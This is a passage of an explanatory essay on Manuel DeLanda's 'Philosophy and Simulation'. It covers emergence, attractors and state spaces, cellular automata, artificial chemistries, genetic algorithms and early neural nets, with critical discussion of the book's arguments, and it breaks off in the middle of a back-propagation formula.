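# Manuel DeLanda's Philosophy and Simulation: Emergence, Neural Networks and Artificial Life

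## How the book explains emergence and why it relies on simulations

Emergence occurs when interacting parts produce a whole with properties, tendencies or capacities that the parts lack. Water, the standard example, is liquid at room temperature and puts out fires, while its components, hydrogen and oxygen, are gases that feed fires. In *Philosophy and Simulation*, Manuel DeLanda (2011) argues that science can explain emergence without denying that it is real, and that computer simulations help to show how.

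DeLanda, born in 1952, made films before he turned to philosophy. Tom Tyler's *Manuel Delanda Annotated Bibliography* lists a dozen short films, mostly from 1975 to 1983, followed by essays and books on warfare, economics, linguistics and self-organising matter. Much of this writing applies the ideas of the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze to scientific problems. Continuum published *Philosophy and Simulation* in 2011.

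The book's eleven chapters begin with a thunderstorm and move through simple computing machines on a grid, the chemical soup in which life began, bacteria, insects, mammals and primate troops. The last three cover Stone Age trade, the first languages and the archaic states, with Egypt and its pyramids as the main case. DeLanda pictures layers that piled up by historical accident and still act on one another in any order, as when a drug alters a mood. Earlier philosophers of emergence had arranged Space-Time, Life, Mind and Deity in a pyramid (pp. 5–6).

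### Properties, tendencies and capacities

When rigid bodies collide, a physicist can work out the result by adding the separate effects. A molecule struck from two directions, for example, ends up in the same place whether the blows land together or in turn. John Stuart Mill and other nineteenth-century philosophers noticed that chemical reactions do not add up in this way. Some of their successors reasoned that if nobody could deduce the properties of water from a law, nobody could explain them either. Samuel Alexander, whose *Space, Time, and Deity* appeared in 1920, thought the honest response was to accept emergent properties with "natural piety".

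DeLanda argues that treating emergence as a brute fact rests on a mistake about explanation (pp. 1–3). The early emergentists were not mystics, and they wanted to rid biology of the "life force". But they equated explaining with deducing from laws, and the only mechanism they could picture was clockwork. DeLanda defines a mechanism as any chain of interactions among parts that produces an emergent effect, so thermostats and transistors qualify as well as clocks. Once someone has traced such a chain, the emergent property is no longer a brute fact. DeLanda still calls it irreducible, by which he means that it belongs to the whole and not to the parts.

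The simplest case is temperature. When hot and cold bodies of water are in contact, energy flows between them until their temperatures are equal. Random collisions almost always lead to this result because there are vastly more ways for the molecules to be uniformly warm than to be sorted into hot and cold. No single molecule has this tendency. A *gradient* is a difference, such as one in temperature, concentration or electric charge, that drives a process until the difference disappears. Gradients drive most of the mechanisms in the book.

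DeLanda uses a kitchen knife to explain the remaining terms (pp. 3–5). Sharpness is a property, which the knife has whether or not anyone uses it. Cutting is a capacity, which the knife may never exercise because it requires something that can be cut. Melting is a tendency, a way the knife will change in the right conditions. It is as emergent as sharpness, because a lone metal atom is neither solid nor liquid. A thing's tendencies are usually few enough to list, but its capacities are not, because they depend on what else it meets. For example, a knife that slices bread can also kill an animal.

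Unused capacities and dormant tendencies pose a problem for a realist, someone who holds that the world has its structure whether or not anybody thinks about it. DeLanda considers them real but not actual. He doesn't call them possibilities because, in his view, possibilities exist only when a mind entertains them (p. 5). In Chapter 1, he argues that the structure of a *possibility space* does exist independently of minds. A possibility space is the set of all states, rules, sequences or strategies open to a system, arranged so that one can study how they are related.

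### Two rhythms, one structure

The argument starts from convection cells and chemical clocks, two processes with almost nothing in common. When a pan of water is heated from below, the bottom layer expands, becomes lighter and tends to rise, while the colder water above tends to sink. Viscosity holds both back until the temperature difference is large enough, and then the two flows join into a rolling circulation, a convection cell. A chemical clock is a reaction that alternates at regular intervals between making one kind of molecule and making another. Its gradients are differences in concentration rather than temperature, and nothing has to travel in a circle. Yet DeLanda writes that either process, if disturbed, soon returns to its old period and amplitude (p. 13).

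The technical name for this is asymptotic stability, and a standard textbook equation shows what it involves. Let *r* be the size of an oscillation, and let it change at the rate

dr/dt = r(1 − r²).

Below 1 the right-hand side is positive, so the oscillation grows; above 1 it is negative, so the oscillation shrinks. From a starting size r₀ the solution is r(t) = 1/√(1 + (1/r₀² − 1)e^(−2t)), which gives these values:

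| Time | Start at 0.5 | Start at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both runs end at 1, so you can't tell from the final state where they began. By contrast, the size of a frictionless pendulum's swing obeys dr/dt = 0, so if a push increases it from 0.5 to 0.6, it stays at 0.6.

Mathematicians picture this in a *state space*, a possibility space with one dimension for each way in which the system can change. A point in it is a momentary state and a curve is a history. If *r* is the distance from the centre and the phase of the beat is the angle, every history in the example, except one that starts exactly at the centre, winds onto the circle of radius 1. That circle is an *attractor*, a feature toward which the system returns after a disturbance. Attractors belong to a wider family of special points and regions that structure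 a possibility space, which the book calls *singularities*. (The word has nothing to do here with runaway machine intelligence.)

DeLanda holds that the causal account of warm water rising explains the flow but not its stability. An account of water and heat also cannot explain why a reaction in a beaker is stable in the same way. A full explanation therefore needs a second, mechanism-independent part that describes the structure of the possibility space, which very different mechanisms can share (pp. 13–18). Topology gives the idea some rigour. In any system with two degrees of freedom, mathematicians find only four types of point singularity and one type of loop; a third dimension brings further kinds of loop and the chaotic attractor. These results depend on the number of degrees of freedom, not on whether they represent temperature, pressure or something else (p. 20).

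An equation can share such a structure too, just as a pan of water and a beaker can. DeLanda uses this to explain why mathematics can model physical processes such as wind, an old puzzle that the physicist Eugene Wigner called the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics. DeLanda argues that the space of solutions to the equations overlaps the possibility space of the physical process, and that the same singularities structure both (p. 19). He concludes that singularities are real, but that they don't exist in a separate Platonic realm. They are immanent to matter and energy in the sense that a singularity needs some material process to exist in, though it doesn't depend on any particular one.

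Two points in this argument are weaker than they look. First, the mechanism often does explain the stability. In the equation above, one term makes small oscillations grow and the other makes large ones shrink. In a real oscillator, each term represents something physical, either a feedback that drives the motion or a loss that limits it. The argument should rest instead on the likeness between mechanisms, which no single mechanism explains. Second, the convection example is slightly inaccurate. In an ordinary, steady convection cell, each parcel of water circulates but the overall pattern of flow does not change, so in state space it is a fixed point, not a loop like the chemical clock. The argument survives because both are stable attractors, and convection does begin to oscillate under stronger heating, but steady convection shares only its stability with the chemical clock, not a rhythm.

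### A thunderstorm from equations

Convection cells are also parts of thunderstorms, which typically contain five to eight of them, each a few kilometres across. Warm moist air rises and cools, its vapour condenses, and the heat this releases drives the air higher, until the rain and hail grow heavy enough to drag the updraft down. Seen from outside, the storm has a central pillar, an anvil-shaped top with a dome pushing through it, and a line of flanking clouds.

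The chapter's central simulation reproduced that shape. DeLanda credits it to Robert Wilhelmson, and it was first shown at the SIGGRAPH computer graphics conference in 1989. The program coupled equations for the flow of a fluid without viscosity to equations for the condensation and freezing of water. It solved them at every point of a three-dimensional grid, where each point represented a box of air one kilometre wide and half a kilometre high. The starting values were measurements of wind, temperature and humidity from a stretch of ocean where a real storm had formed. The solutions for each instant became the inputs for the next. A pillar, an anvil, a dome and a flanking line of clouds appeared, though nobody had programmed any of them. Weightless marker spheres added to the graphics made the updraft and downdraft visible (pp. 15–16).

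The researchers ignored the rotation of the earth and did not model the molecules at the sea surface, whose friction with the air they fed in as an outside disturbance. DeLanda explains their success by the stability of emergent properties. Countless arrangements of molecular motion can produce the same temperature, so a storm model can use temperature without tracking molecules (p. 14). This explanation is persuasive and needs no special metaphysics. The result also shows that fluid flow and condensation, given the right starting air, are enough to produce an anvil in the model. But it is poor evidence for a structure independent of mechanism. The model matches the storm at least in part because it describes the storm's mechanism, since physicists wrote into its equations the balance of mass, momentum and energy that real air obeys.

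### Structure in the world or in the description

That suggests a rival reading of the whole argument, in which the shared structure belongs to our descriptions. Somebody has to choose the variables before there is a state space, and DeLanda himself says that judging which changes matter is part of the art of modelling (p. 19). Two systems described by equations of the same form will have attractors of the same form. On this reading, the likeness is mathematical, and nothing else in the world is needed to account for it. Similarly, neither seven apples nor seven oranges can be divided evenly between two children, but nobody supposes that the oddness of seven is a force acting on both.

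The rival reading goes too far if it makes stability itself a matter of description. A chemical clock returns to its rhythm after a disturbance whether or not anyone has drawn its state space. The remaining question is how much more than this stability to believe in. Mark Bedau, a philosopher who starts from similar examples, commits himself to less than DeLanda does. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, he calls a property of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from complete knowledge of the parts, but only by simulating their interactions step by step. No shortcut formula exists, even for an infinitely fast calculator. Bedau's example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. One has to run a certain five-cell pattern to learn whether it grows forever, and it turns out to settle down after 1,103 steps.

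Bedau accepts that weak emergence, so defined, is in some cases only a fact about how much work a calculation takes, but he denies this for others. Suppose a transit strike causes a traffic jam that makes a whole office late. Tracing every car that blocked every other car would give a complete account of the jam, but it would not show that everyone would have been late even with entirely different cars on the road, because the strike had pushed traffic above a critical density. Bedau takes regularities of this kind, which hold across an indefinite variety of details, as signs of an objective large-scale structure. The jam still consists only of cars, and its power to delay people is only their combined power to do so.

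This partly supports DeLanda. Both philosophers take insensitivity to detail as a mark of something objective. But the robustness in Bedau's cases holds across many arrangements of one kind of system, such as cars or cells, whereas DeLanda needs it to hold across kinds as different as a fluid and a chemical reaction. Their notions of emergence also differ. The equation for *r* has a shortcut solution, so the settling of *r* at 1 is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, although it is a model case of DeLanda's mechanism-independent structure. Temperature, which DeLanda calls irreducible, seems to be what Bedau calls a merely "resultant" property, since it follows from averaging the molecules' energies.

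The evidence in Chapter 1 supports the belief that there are objective facts about what systems would do if disturbed, and that these facts are mathematically related across different materials. It does not justify treating singularities as "real and efficient as causes", in DeLanda's phrase (p. 19). His requirement that singularities exist only in some material process or other favors the more modest view. He is also more cautious at the end of the book, where he qualifies his account of why models work with the condition that it "turns out to be correct" (p. 203).

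### Simulations as laboratories

State space works well for tendencies, which are few and which mathematicians know how to map. No comparable tool exists for capacities, and DeLanda concedes that their possibility spaces are far less well understood. The book therefore relies on simulations to explore them. A programmer can simulate the interactions in which capacities appear, vary them many times and look for features that persist (pp. 20–21). Anyone with the program can repeat the run, so researchers can study the result as if it were a laboratory phenomenon.

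Martin Neumann, who reviewed the book for the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, objects that philosophers dispute this comparison with the laboratory and that DeLanda does not discuss the dispute, including well-known work by Eric Winsberg and Paul Humphreys. He says DeLanda also neglects the recent literature on emergence, and that many of the models date from the mid-1990s and very few from the decade before publication. The endnotes support the complaint about emergence. Those to the Introduction cite nothing later than 1931, and the only citation of Bedau is to a co-authored paper on evolutionary dynamics.

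The omission matters because Jaegwon Kim, one of the philosophers Neumann wanted the book to discuss, had asked what an emergent property could do if the motions of the parts already suffice for everything that happens. Bedau answers that the large-scale cause is identical to the small-scale causes taken together, so the two cannot compete. DeLanda owes some answer too, since he speaks of singularities as efficient. Neumann wants to see a scholarly discussion before forming an opinion on DeLanda's realism, though he admires the calm way the book lets simulations and equations complement each other.

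In *The Plane of Obscurity* (2011), the philosopher of technology Yuk Hui says he thinks DeLanda doesn't question the status of the simulations themselves. A simulation can show only what a computer can express, and its author has fixed the functions and parameters in advance. Hui asks whether there might be emergent processes that no computer could simulate, and whether DeLanda has turned a way of knowing into an account of what exists. He compares DeLanda to a short-sighted man who forgets that he sees the world through his glasses.

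On pages 34–35, DeLanda places simulations between formal theory and laboratory experiment, citing the historian of science Peter Galison. Unlike an equation, a simulation lets the researcher follow a process as it unfolds. Because the parameters stand for assumptions about the environment, running the program again with other values tests whether the outcome depends on those assumptions. DeLanda also acknowledges that the way a simulation is built can affect its results, and mentions simulated fluids that behave incorrectly because their grid has square rather than hexagonal cells.

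That is a reasonable reply to the worry that a programmer has tuned the result, but it doesn't answer Hui, because varying the parameters cannot expose an assumption that every run shares. The storm simulation could be checked against the shape of real clouds. Where no such comparison is available, a robust result is a finding about the model, and its bearing on the world remains a hypothesis.

### Synthetic reason and assemblages

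DeLanda does not appear to define "synthetic reason", a phrase in the book's subtitle. He comes closest when he gives philosophy the task of synthesising the results of simulations and mathematics into a single materialist picture of the world (p. 6), and when he asks for a concept that makes sense of both synthesis and analysis (p. 184).

The phrase is much older than the book and comes from a 1993 essay, "Virtual Environments and the Emergence of Synthetic Reason", which grew out of De Landa's shorter 1992 piece, *Virtual environments as intuition synthesisers*. According to Tyler, the essay contrasts the synthetic, bottom-up approaches typical of artificial life research with the analytic, top-down approaches of early artificial intelligence. De Landa also writes that virtual worlds can "synthesize the intuitions" people need to give up old ideas, in a sentence quoted in the blog post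 *comments on "virtual environments and the emergence of synthetic reason"* (2014). Hui takes the phrase to mean reasoning that does not reduce to deduction and that computation and mathematical models capture better.

These accounts are broadly compatible. Reasoning synthetically means putting parts together, letting them interact and learning from the whole that results, whereas an analyst would take the whole apart or derive it from principles. The phrase describes a method for people who use simulations and does not imply that the simulations themselves reason.

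The appendix connects this to *assemblage theory*, which DeLanda had developed in earlier books from the work of Deleuze and Félix Guattari. An assemblage is a whole that is irreducible but decomposable. An animal dies if its heart is removed, but the heart can go on beating in another body, so the part's identity does not depend on the whole (p. 184). Each assemblage is a historical individual with a beginning and an end. DeLanda describes its condition with two adjustable settings. *Territorialization* rises as the parts become more uniform and the boundary sharper, and *coding* rises as genes or language fix more of the assemblage's identity. A bacterium whose genes determine all its behaviour is more highly coded than an animal that learns.

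DeLanda calls the structure of an assemblage's possibility space its *diagram*. This is a new name for the mechanism-independent structure of Chapter 1, which was not a new idea there either. John Protevi's *Manuel DeLanda, Intensive Science and Virtual Philosophy*, an outline of DeLanda's 2002 book, already explains Deleuze's term "virtual" as "mechanism-independent". The appendix redescribes every case in the book, from storms to states, in terms of assemblages and diagrams. It offers no separate argument that diagrams exist, so the doubts about singularities apply to diagrams too.

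## Cellular automata, artificial chemistries and genetic algorithms

After the thunderstorm, DeLanda turns to simulations whose parts are not physical, to see whether emergence works the same way. The simplest is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state simultaneously, each according to its neighbours' states. In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970, a cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and a dead cell with exactly three comes alive. All other cells die or stay dead.

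In the Game of Life, most starting patterns soon disappear or shrink to a few small survivors. A square of four live cells, called a block, never changes. A glider has five live cells and regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. The cells themselves don't move, so DeLanda counts the glider as a new entity with a tendency of its own (p. 24). Its capacities show up in collisions. Two gliders can meet in 73 ways, of which 28 destroy both, six leave a block and two leave a single glider.

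Enthusiasts have built machinery from such collisions. A glider gun emits a glider every 30 steps, and an "eater" destroys whatever hits it and then regains its shape. Together they make an And gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. A glider stands for 1 and a gap for 0. The gun fires a steady stream of gliders into the eater, and two input streams cross this stream one after the other. A glider in the first input destroys one of the gun's gliders, which opens a gap for a glider in the second input to pass through. If the first input has a gap, the gun's glider survives and destroys the second input's glider.

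In 2000, Paul Rendell used parts like these to build a working Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of instructions. The machine has three internal states and three symbols, and nine memory cells hold its table. DeLanda cites this machine as evidence that emergent things can serve as parts of larger emergent things (pp. 25–27).

### The space of rules

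The mechanism of the Game of Life is its rule, but DeLanda also looks in the space of possible rules for a mechanism-independent reason why gliders appear at all. In a single row of cells with two states, 0 and 1, where each cell responds to itself and its two neighbours, the three cells can form 2³ = 8 patterns. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Life's neighbourhood has nine cells, which gives 2⁹ = 512 patterns and 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible rules.

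The physicist Stephen Wolfram sorted cellular automaton rules into four classes by their long-run behaviour. *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield, 1993) describes the classes as follows. In class 1, every starting pattern leads to the same fixed pattern. In class 2, the grid settles into a fixed pattern or short cycle that depends on the starting pattern. Class 3 rules produce patterns that look random. Class 4 rules, which include the Game of Life, produce complex localised structures, some of them long-lived.

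Rules have no natural order, so Christopher Langton ordered them by a number called λ, which for two-state rules is the fraction of neighbourhoods that produce a 1. In Life, a dead cell comes alive in 56 of its 256 neighbourhoods and a live cell survives in 84, so λ is 140/512, or about 0.27. Langton found that as λ rises from 0 to ½, average behaviour passes through classes 1, 2, 4 and 3, in that order. DeLanda concludes that complex rules are rare and lie between order and randomness. He treats the four classes as the singularities of rule space, and their existence and distribution as the mechanism-independent part of the explanation of gliders (pp. 29–30).

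This explanation is close to circular. A rule belongs to class 4 because it produces things like gliders, so belonging to the class can't also explain them. Mitchell and colleagues add that Wolfram never defined the class rigorously. An independent measure such as λ would avoid the circularity if it predicted behaviour well, but it can fail badly, as two of the 256 one-dimensional rules show. The majority rule gives each cell the most common value among itself and its two neighbours, and soon freezes. Rule 30, which gives a 1 after 001, 010, 011 and 100, produces apparent randomness. Both have a λ of ½. Langton didn't claim that λ works for such a small set of rules, but behaviour at a given λ also varies widely in larger sets.

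Langton also proposed that rules capable of complex computation lie near the transition to chaos. Norman Packard seemed to confirm this in 1988 with a genetic algorithm, a program that improves coded solutions by repeated selection, copying, mutation and recombination. It evolved rules to decide whether a row of cells began with more 1s than 0s, and about 66% of the final rules fell near the two critical values of λ, roughly 0.25 and 0.80. When Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber ran a similar experiment 30 times in *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, only 5 of the 3,000 final rules fell near those values. The rest clustered around ½ for a reason unrelated to chaos. The task treats 0 and 1 alike, so a rule that favours either will misjudge some rows. Packard's clustering was probably an artefact of his particular algorithm.

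Mitchell and colleagues state that they have not disproved the general hypothesis, and DeLanda does not claim that evolution favours the edge of chaos. His argument depends on the order of the classes, and the evidence for that order is a trend in averages. His notes to the chapter cite Langton and Wolfram but not the re-examination by Mitchell and colleagues.

On page 30, DeLanda rejects two inferences from the existence of class 4 rules. The first is that such rules by themselves produce complex automata. Blocks and gliders arise unaided because they are small and many histories lead to them, but Rendell's machine took people countless hours of skilled work. The second is that the universe is a giant cellular automaton. People can build a universal Turing machine in Life, one that imitates any other Turing machine when given its description, and ordinary computers approximate such a machine.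 Life can therefore simulate a storm, but so can any other universal machine, so we learn little from this about what storms are.

DeLanda sees a more informative link to physics in lattice-gas automata. Their rules move simulated particles around a grid and make them collide, and vortices and convection appear in averages over many cells. The resemblance to real fluids is less puzzling than it is with equations, because the programmers built in features of molecular motion such as reversibility and conservation (pp. 31–34).

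### Molecules made of programs

Unlike water molecules, which keep their identity when they collide, molecules in the soup where life began reacted to form new kinds of molecule, so the possibility space itself grew. In Chapter 3, DeLanda asks how long chains that could catalyse, or speed up, reactions might have formed there. Living cells use genes to make such chains, but they need the chains to maintain the genes. The solution may have been an autocatalytic loop, a set of molecules in which each one's production is catalysed by another member.

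The biologist Stuart Kauffman used a counting argument to suggest that loops were likely. Two shorter chains can join to form a chain of *n* units in *n* − 1 ways, so as chains get longer, the number of possible reactions grows faster than the number of kinds of molecule. If catalytic powers are distributed at random, a closed loop becomes very probable once chains pass some critical length (pp. 41–42).

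Two simulations built on different principles support this. The first, Richard Bagley and Doyne Farmer's *metadynamics*, tracks the concentrations of molecules. It feeds short chains into a simulated reactor and solves the rate equations until the concentrations reach a steady state. Then it adds equations for new molecules that have become common enough, drops the equations for molecules that have become rare, and solves again. When the composition stops changing, the researchers check whether the surviving reactions form a loop.

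The code of Walter Fontana's *Turing gas* represents individual molecules, without concentrations or rates. Each molecule is a small program that takes another program as its input and returns a third. An enzyme is similarly both a chain that others can cut or join and a tool that cuts or joins others. A run begins with about 1,000 random programs. The computer picks two, applies one to the other and adds the product to the population. It then removes a program at random to keep the total constant, and repeats. Since every program is eventually removed, a kind of program lasts only if others keep making it. In the simplest loop, two programs make each other (pp. 44–46).

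DeLanda argues that agreement between such different simulations makes it less likely that loops are an artefact of either. That is sound as far as it goes, since a mistake in handling rates could not affect a program that has none. But both simulations assume perfect stirring, and DeLanda says only that their agreement "may be evidence" about real chemistry (p. 46). He also leaves out the awkward result that the gas often filled up with copies of the identity function, as Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) recall in *Computational Life*. This function returns whatever it receives, so it yields itself when applied to itself, and researchers had to ban it from some experiments.

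Agüera y Arcas and colleagues built a successor to the Turing gas that starts with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. The computer joins two strings end to end, runs them as one program that can overwrite itself, and cuts the result in half. Although nothing scores the programs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of runs. This happened about as often without random mutation. It happened within the first 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so lucky starting strings were not the main cause. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

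A team including two of the same researchers has since revised that conclusion. A takeover reveals only that a copier has spread, whereas Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, could detect the first copier directly, by running each program through five rounds of copying onto random bytes. They then compared the interacting soup with plain random sampling:

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
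|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random, all bytes equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random, half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte for 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Copiers can be found without interaction, but they need it to spread. This gives DeLanda some support, since their first appearance depends on how common they are in the space. So does the language SUBLEQ, where the shortest copier the 2024 team could write was 60 bytes long and none ever arose by itself. But the processes in the lower three rows of the table all sample the same space of 64-byte strings, and their waiting times differ by a factor of about 300. What is likely to emerge therefore depends on both the structure of the possibility space and the mechanism that draws from it.

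### Search by selection

Self-sustaining loops cannot store information or pass on their advantages, so Chapter 4 adds molecules that copy themselves and models them with genetic algorithms. A programmer codes possible solutions to a problem as strings of symbols. The computer then repeatedly scores every string with a fitness function, chooses which strings to copy and how often, and varies the copies by mutation or by *crossover*, which cuts two strings and swaps their ends. In one industrial application, the strings encode pressure settings for the compressors along a gas pipeline, and settings that use less power score higher.

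DeLanda pictures the search as a walk over a *fitness landscape*. Each possible string is a point, its neighbours are the strings one mutation away, and its height is its fitness. A string of RNA (a molecule that can both carry information and catalyse reactions) with 70 units of four types has 210 neighbours, out of some 10⁴² possible strings. If each unit contributes to fitness separately, the landscape has a single peak that any uphill path will reach. If every unit affects every other, the landscape has many steep local peaks, and a population gets stuck on one of them. Evolution does best between these extremes, where a few units interact and the high peaks lie close together (pp. 51–52).

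On such a landscape, RNA evolves as a cloud of related mutants, and too many copying errors disperse the cloud. To estimate the limit roughly, suppose the fittest string copies itself twice as fast as the rest, and each unit has a probability *u* of being miscopied. All 70 units are copied correctly with probability (1 − *u*)⁷⁰, so the string persists only while 2(1 − *u*)⁷⁰ is greater than 1, which requires *u* to be below about 1%.

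Peter Schuster tested for such an error threshold with 3,000 simulated strings of 70 units. All the units were identical at the start, so no string could fold. Fitness was the stability of the folded shape, estimated from a two-dimensional version because the program could not compute the three-dimensional one. The population evolved strings that could fold, but only when the error rate was below the threshold. DeLanda calls this a relatively limited result (p. 56), and it is, since theory had predicted it and the strings are still far from having a genetic code.

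Most industrial applications rely on crossover more than mutation. The usual explanation is that crossover brings together "building blocks", good partial solutions found in different strings. John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, described such blocks with *schemata*, patterns in which # stands for either symbol. The schema ###1#####0 covers every ten-bit string with a 1 in fourth place and a 0 in tenth. Holland's *schema theorem* sets a lower bound on how a schema spreads. If *m* strings match it now, and every string undergoes crossover but none mutates, then

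expected matches in the next generation ≥ *m* × (*f*/*F*) × (1 − *d*/(*L* − 1)),

where *f* is the average fitness of the matching strings, *F* that of the whole population, *L* the length of a string and *d* the distance between the schema's outermost fixed places. A ten-bit string has nine places to cut. Six of them separate the fixed symbols of ###1#####0, but only one separates those of #10#######. If both schemata are 1.5 times as fit as average, the bound is 1.5 × 3/9 = 0.5 for the first and 1.5 × 8/9 ≈ 1.33 for the second. The theorem therefore guarantees that the compact schema will spread, while the scattered one would have to be more than three times as fit as average to get the same guarantee.

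The theorem in effect identifies the building blocks that the algorithm "can't fail to find", as the statistician Cosma Shalizi puts it in *Game Rules, or, Emergence according to Holland*. DeLanda notes that the theorem does not show how these blocks combine into a complete solution (p. 63). He finds some evidence for building blocks in biology, where the stretches of a gene that code for working parts of a protein are often separated by noncoding stretches, so the gene can be cut between them without harm.

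*Genetic programming* applies the same cycle to whole programs, which it represents as branching trees of functions. John Koza's group used it to recover a real metabolic pathway of four reactions, including a feedback loop. The fitness function compared only the concentration of the final product with the known values. Starting from 100,000 random programs, the search found the layout of the pathway in about 120 generations and came close to its reaction rates in about 100 more. The equations for single reactions came from biochemists' models, so the search discovered only how the reactions connect and how fast they run (p. 60).

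DeLanda acknowledges that in a genetic algorithm the programmer sets the problem, scores the answers and decides which ones reproduce, and "the only thing that emerges" is "specific solutions to specific problems" (p. 54). The process resembles the breeding of farm animals more than natural selection (p. 64).

That limit still applies to the most powerful systems of this type. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps a population of programs and selects among them, but a language model proposes the changes instead of random mutation and crossover. People still supply the evaluator that scores each program. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

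DeLanda also describes protein folding as an unsolved problem that uses more supercomputer time than any other (p. 40). This obstacle has largely gone since 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods do. Two of AlphaFold 2's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A simulation of early evolution would still need to predict what a molecule can catalyse from its shape.

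### Fitness inside the simulation

Chapter 5 describes simulated creatures whose bodies have needs, so that the problems they face can also emerge. In Holland's program Echo, a creature's chromosome is a string of letters, and the same letters are its food. It reproduces when it has collected enough of them to copy itself, so no outside function scores it. Parts of the string serve as tags. If only one creature's offence tag matches the other's defence tag, that creature eats some or all of the other. If both match, they exchange resources. A chromosome's fitness therefore depends on which other creatures are around, and predators become less fit when their prey evolve a better defence. The interactions are less lifelike, because an external procedure compares the tags and determines the outcome (pp. 75–76).

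Echo was a natural candidate for open-ended evolution, the continual production of new adaptations. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) devised a test for this in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*. They gave each kind of creature a counter that rises by one for every time step in which the kind exists, and they tracked how many kinds were present and how many new ones lasted. Because useless kinds can also survive for a while by luck, they also ran a "neutral shadow" of Echo, with births and deaths at the same moments but parents chosen at random. Echo's evolution did not show the apparently unbounded growth in diversity seen in the fossil record of the past half-billion years or so, in which new families keep appearing.

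DeLanda replies that the experiment did not control for reproductive isolation. Most of the fossils come from organisms that split into separate species, whereas bacteria share genes so freely that they form something like one planetary gene pool (pp. 77–79). Two details of the experiment support his reply. Echo can have many sites, but these runs had only one, so no population could become geographically isolated. Bedau and colleagues also compare mating in Echo to gene exchange in bacteria. The comparison between Echo and the fossil record is also loose because it matches individual genotypes with whole families of fossils. Still, DeLanda is proposing a better experiment, and he cites no one who has run it.

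Bedau applied the same statistics to several other systems, including Tierra, in which self-copying programs compete for computer time and memory. According to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, all of them, like Echo, failed to match the fossil record. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) defends this test as the best available, though few researchers use it, and points out that it can't show whether new traits build on earlier ones. Researchers are still refining the measures. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of a cellular automaton with continuous states and a fixed total mass, uses one that gives no credit for periods of stasis.

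Tierra needed a hand-written ancestor, but self-copying programs have since arisen from random code. It is less clear whether these programs evolve by combining building blocks. When Knierim and colleagues cancelled interactions that joined pieces of code beyond a set level of complexity, self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over. The researchers still believe that recombination is powerful in biology, but consider a good computational version of it an open problem.

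## Neural networks and what the book says about machine intelligence

Genetic algorithms model learning by a species, because solutions appear over many generations. An animal with neurons can also learn within its own lifetime. DeLanda models this in Chapters 6 and 7 of *Philosophy and Simulation* with neural nets, which are networks of simple units whose weighted connections change through training or simulated evolution. Because nobody knows what a representation in an insect's mind is like, except that it cannot be symbolic, he looks for simulations that share a capacity with real neurons even if the mechanism differs (p. 84).

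His main example of such a capacity is classical conditioning. A honey bee extends its mouthparts by reflex when sugar touches its antennae, and if an odour regularly accompanies the sugar, the odour alone eventually triggers the reflex. DeLanda thinks the bee links the odour to a representation of the sugar and not just to a movement. His evidence is that animals still form such associations when experimenters paralyse them during training, so that they cannot perform the reflex (p. 84).

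### Why a net needs hidden units

The simplest net, the perceptron, connects a layer of input units directly to a layer of output units. Each output unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and becomes active if the total reaches a threshold. In DeLanda's account of training, the experimenter sets both the input pattern and the desired output pattern. A connection then grows stronger if the units at its two ends are both active and weaker if both are inactive (p. 85). But Frank Rosenblatt, who devised the perceptron in the late 1950s, trained it by correcting errors. His rule adjusts the weights of the active inputs only when the output is wrong.

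The two rules can give different results. Suppose an animal must respond to a light and a sound together, but not to the light alone. Under the joint-activity rule, every pairing strengthens the light's connection and showing the light alone never weakens it, so eventually the light triggers the response by itself. Rosenblatt's rule weakens the connection whenever that happens.

Neither rule can teach a single threshold unit to respond to a light or a sound but not to both, which is the book's example of what perceptrons cannot do (pp. 87–88). If w₁ and w₂ are the weights for light and sound and θ is the threshold, the task sets four conditions:

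- no stimulus, no response: θ > 0
- light alone, response: w₁ ≥ θ
- sound alone, response: w₂ ≥ θ
- both, no response: w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition.

Two units in a *hidden layer*, between input and output, solve the problem. Every connection from the inputs has a weight of 1. Hidden unit A has a threshold of 0.5, so either stimulus activates it. Hidden unit B has a threshold of 1.5, so it activates only when both stimuli are present. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, and its connections from A and B have weights of 1 and −1, respectively.

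| Stimulus | A | B | Total at output | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Light | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Sound | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

Nobody can choose thousands of weights by hand, and a trainer who knows the right output still doesn't know what each hidden unit should do. Back-propagation solves this by working out how much each weight contributes to the error. It needs units with a smooth response instead of a sharp threshold, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. For one output unit with activity *y* and target *t*, let the error be E = ½(*y* − *t*)². Each weight then changes by

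Δw = −η ∂E/∂w,

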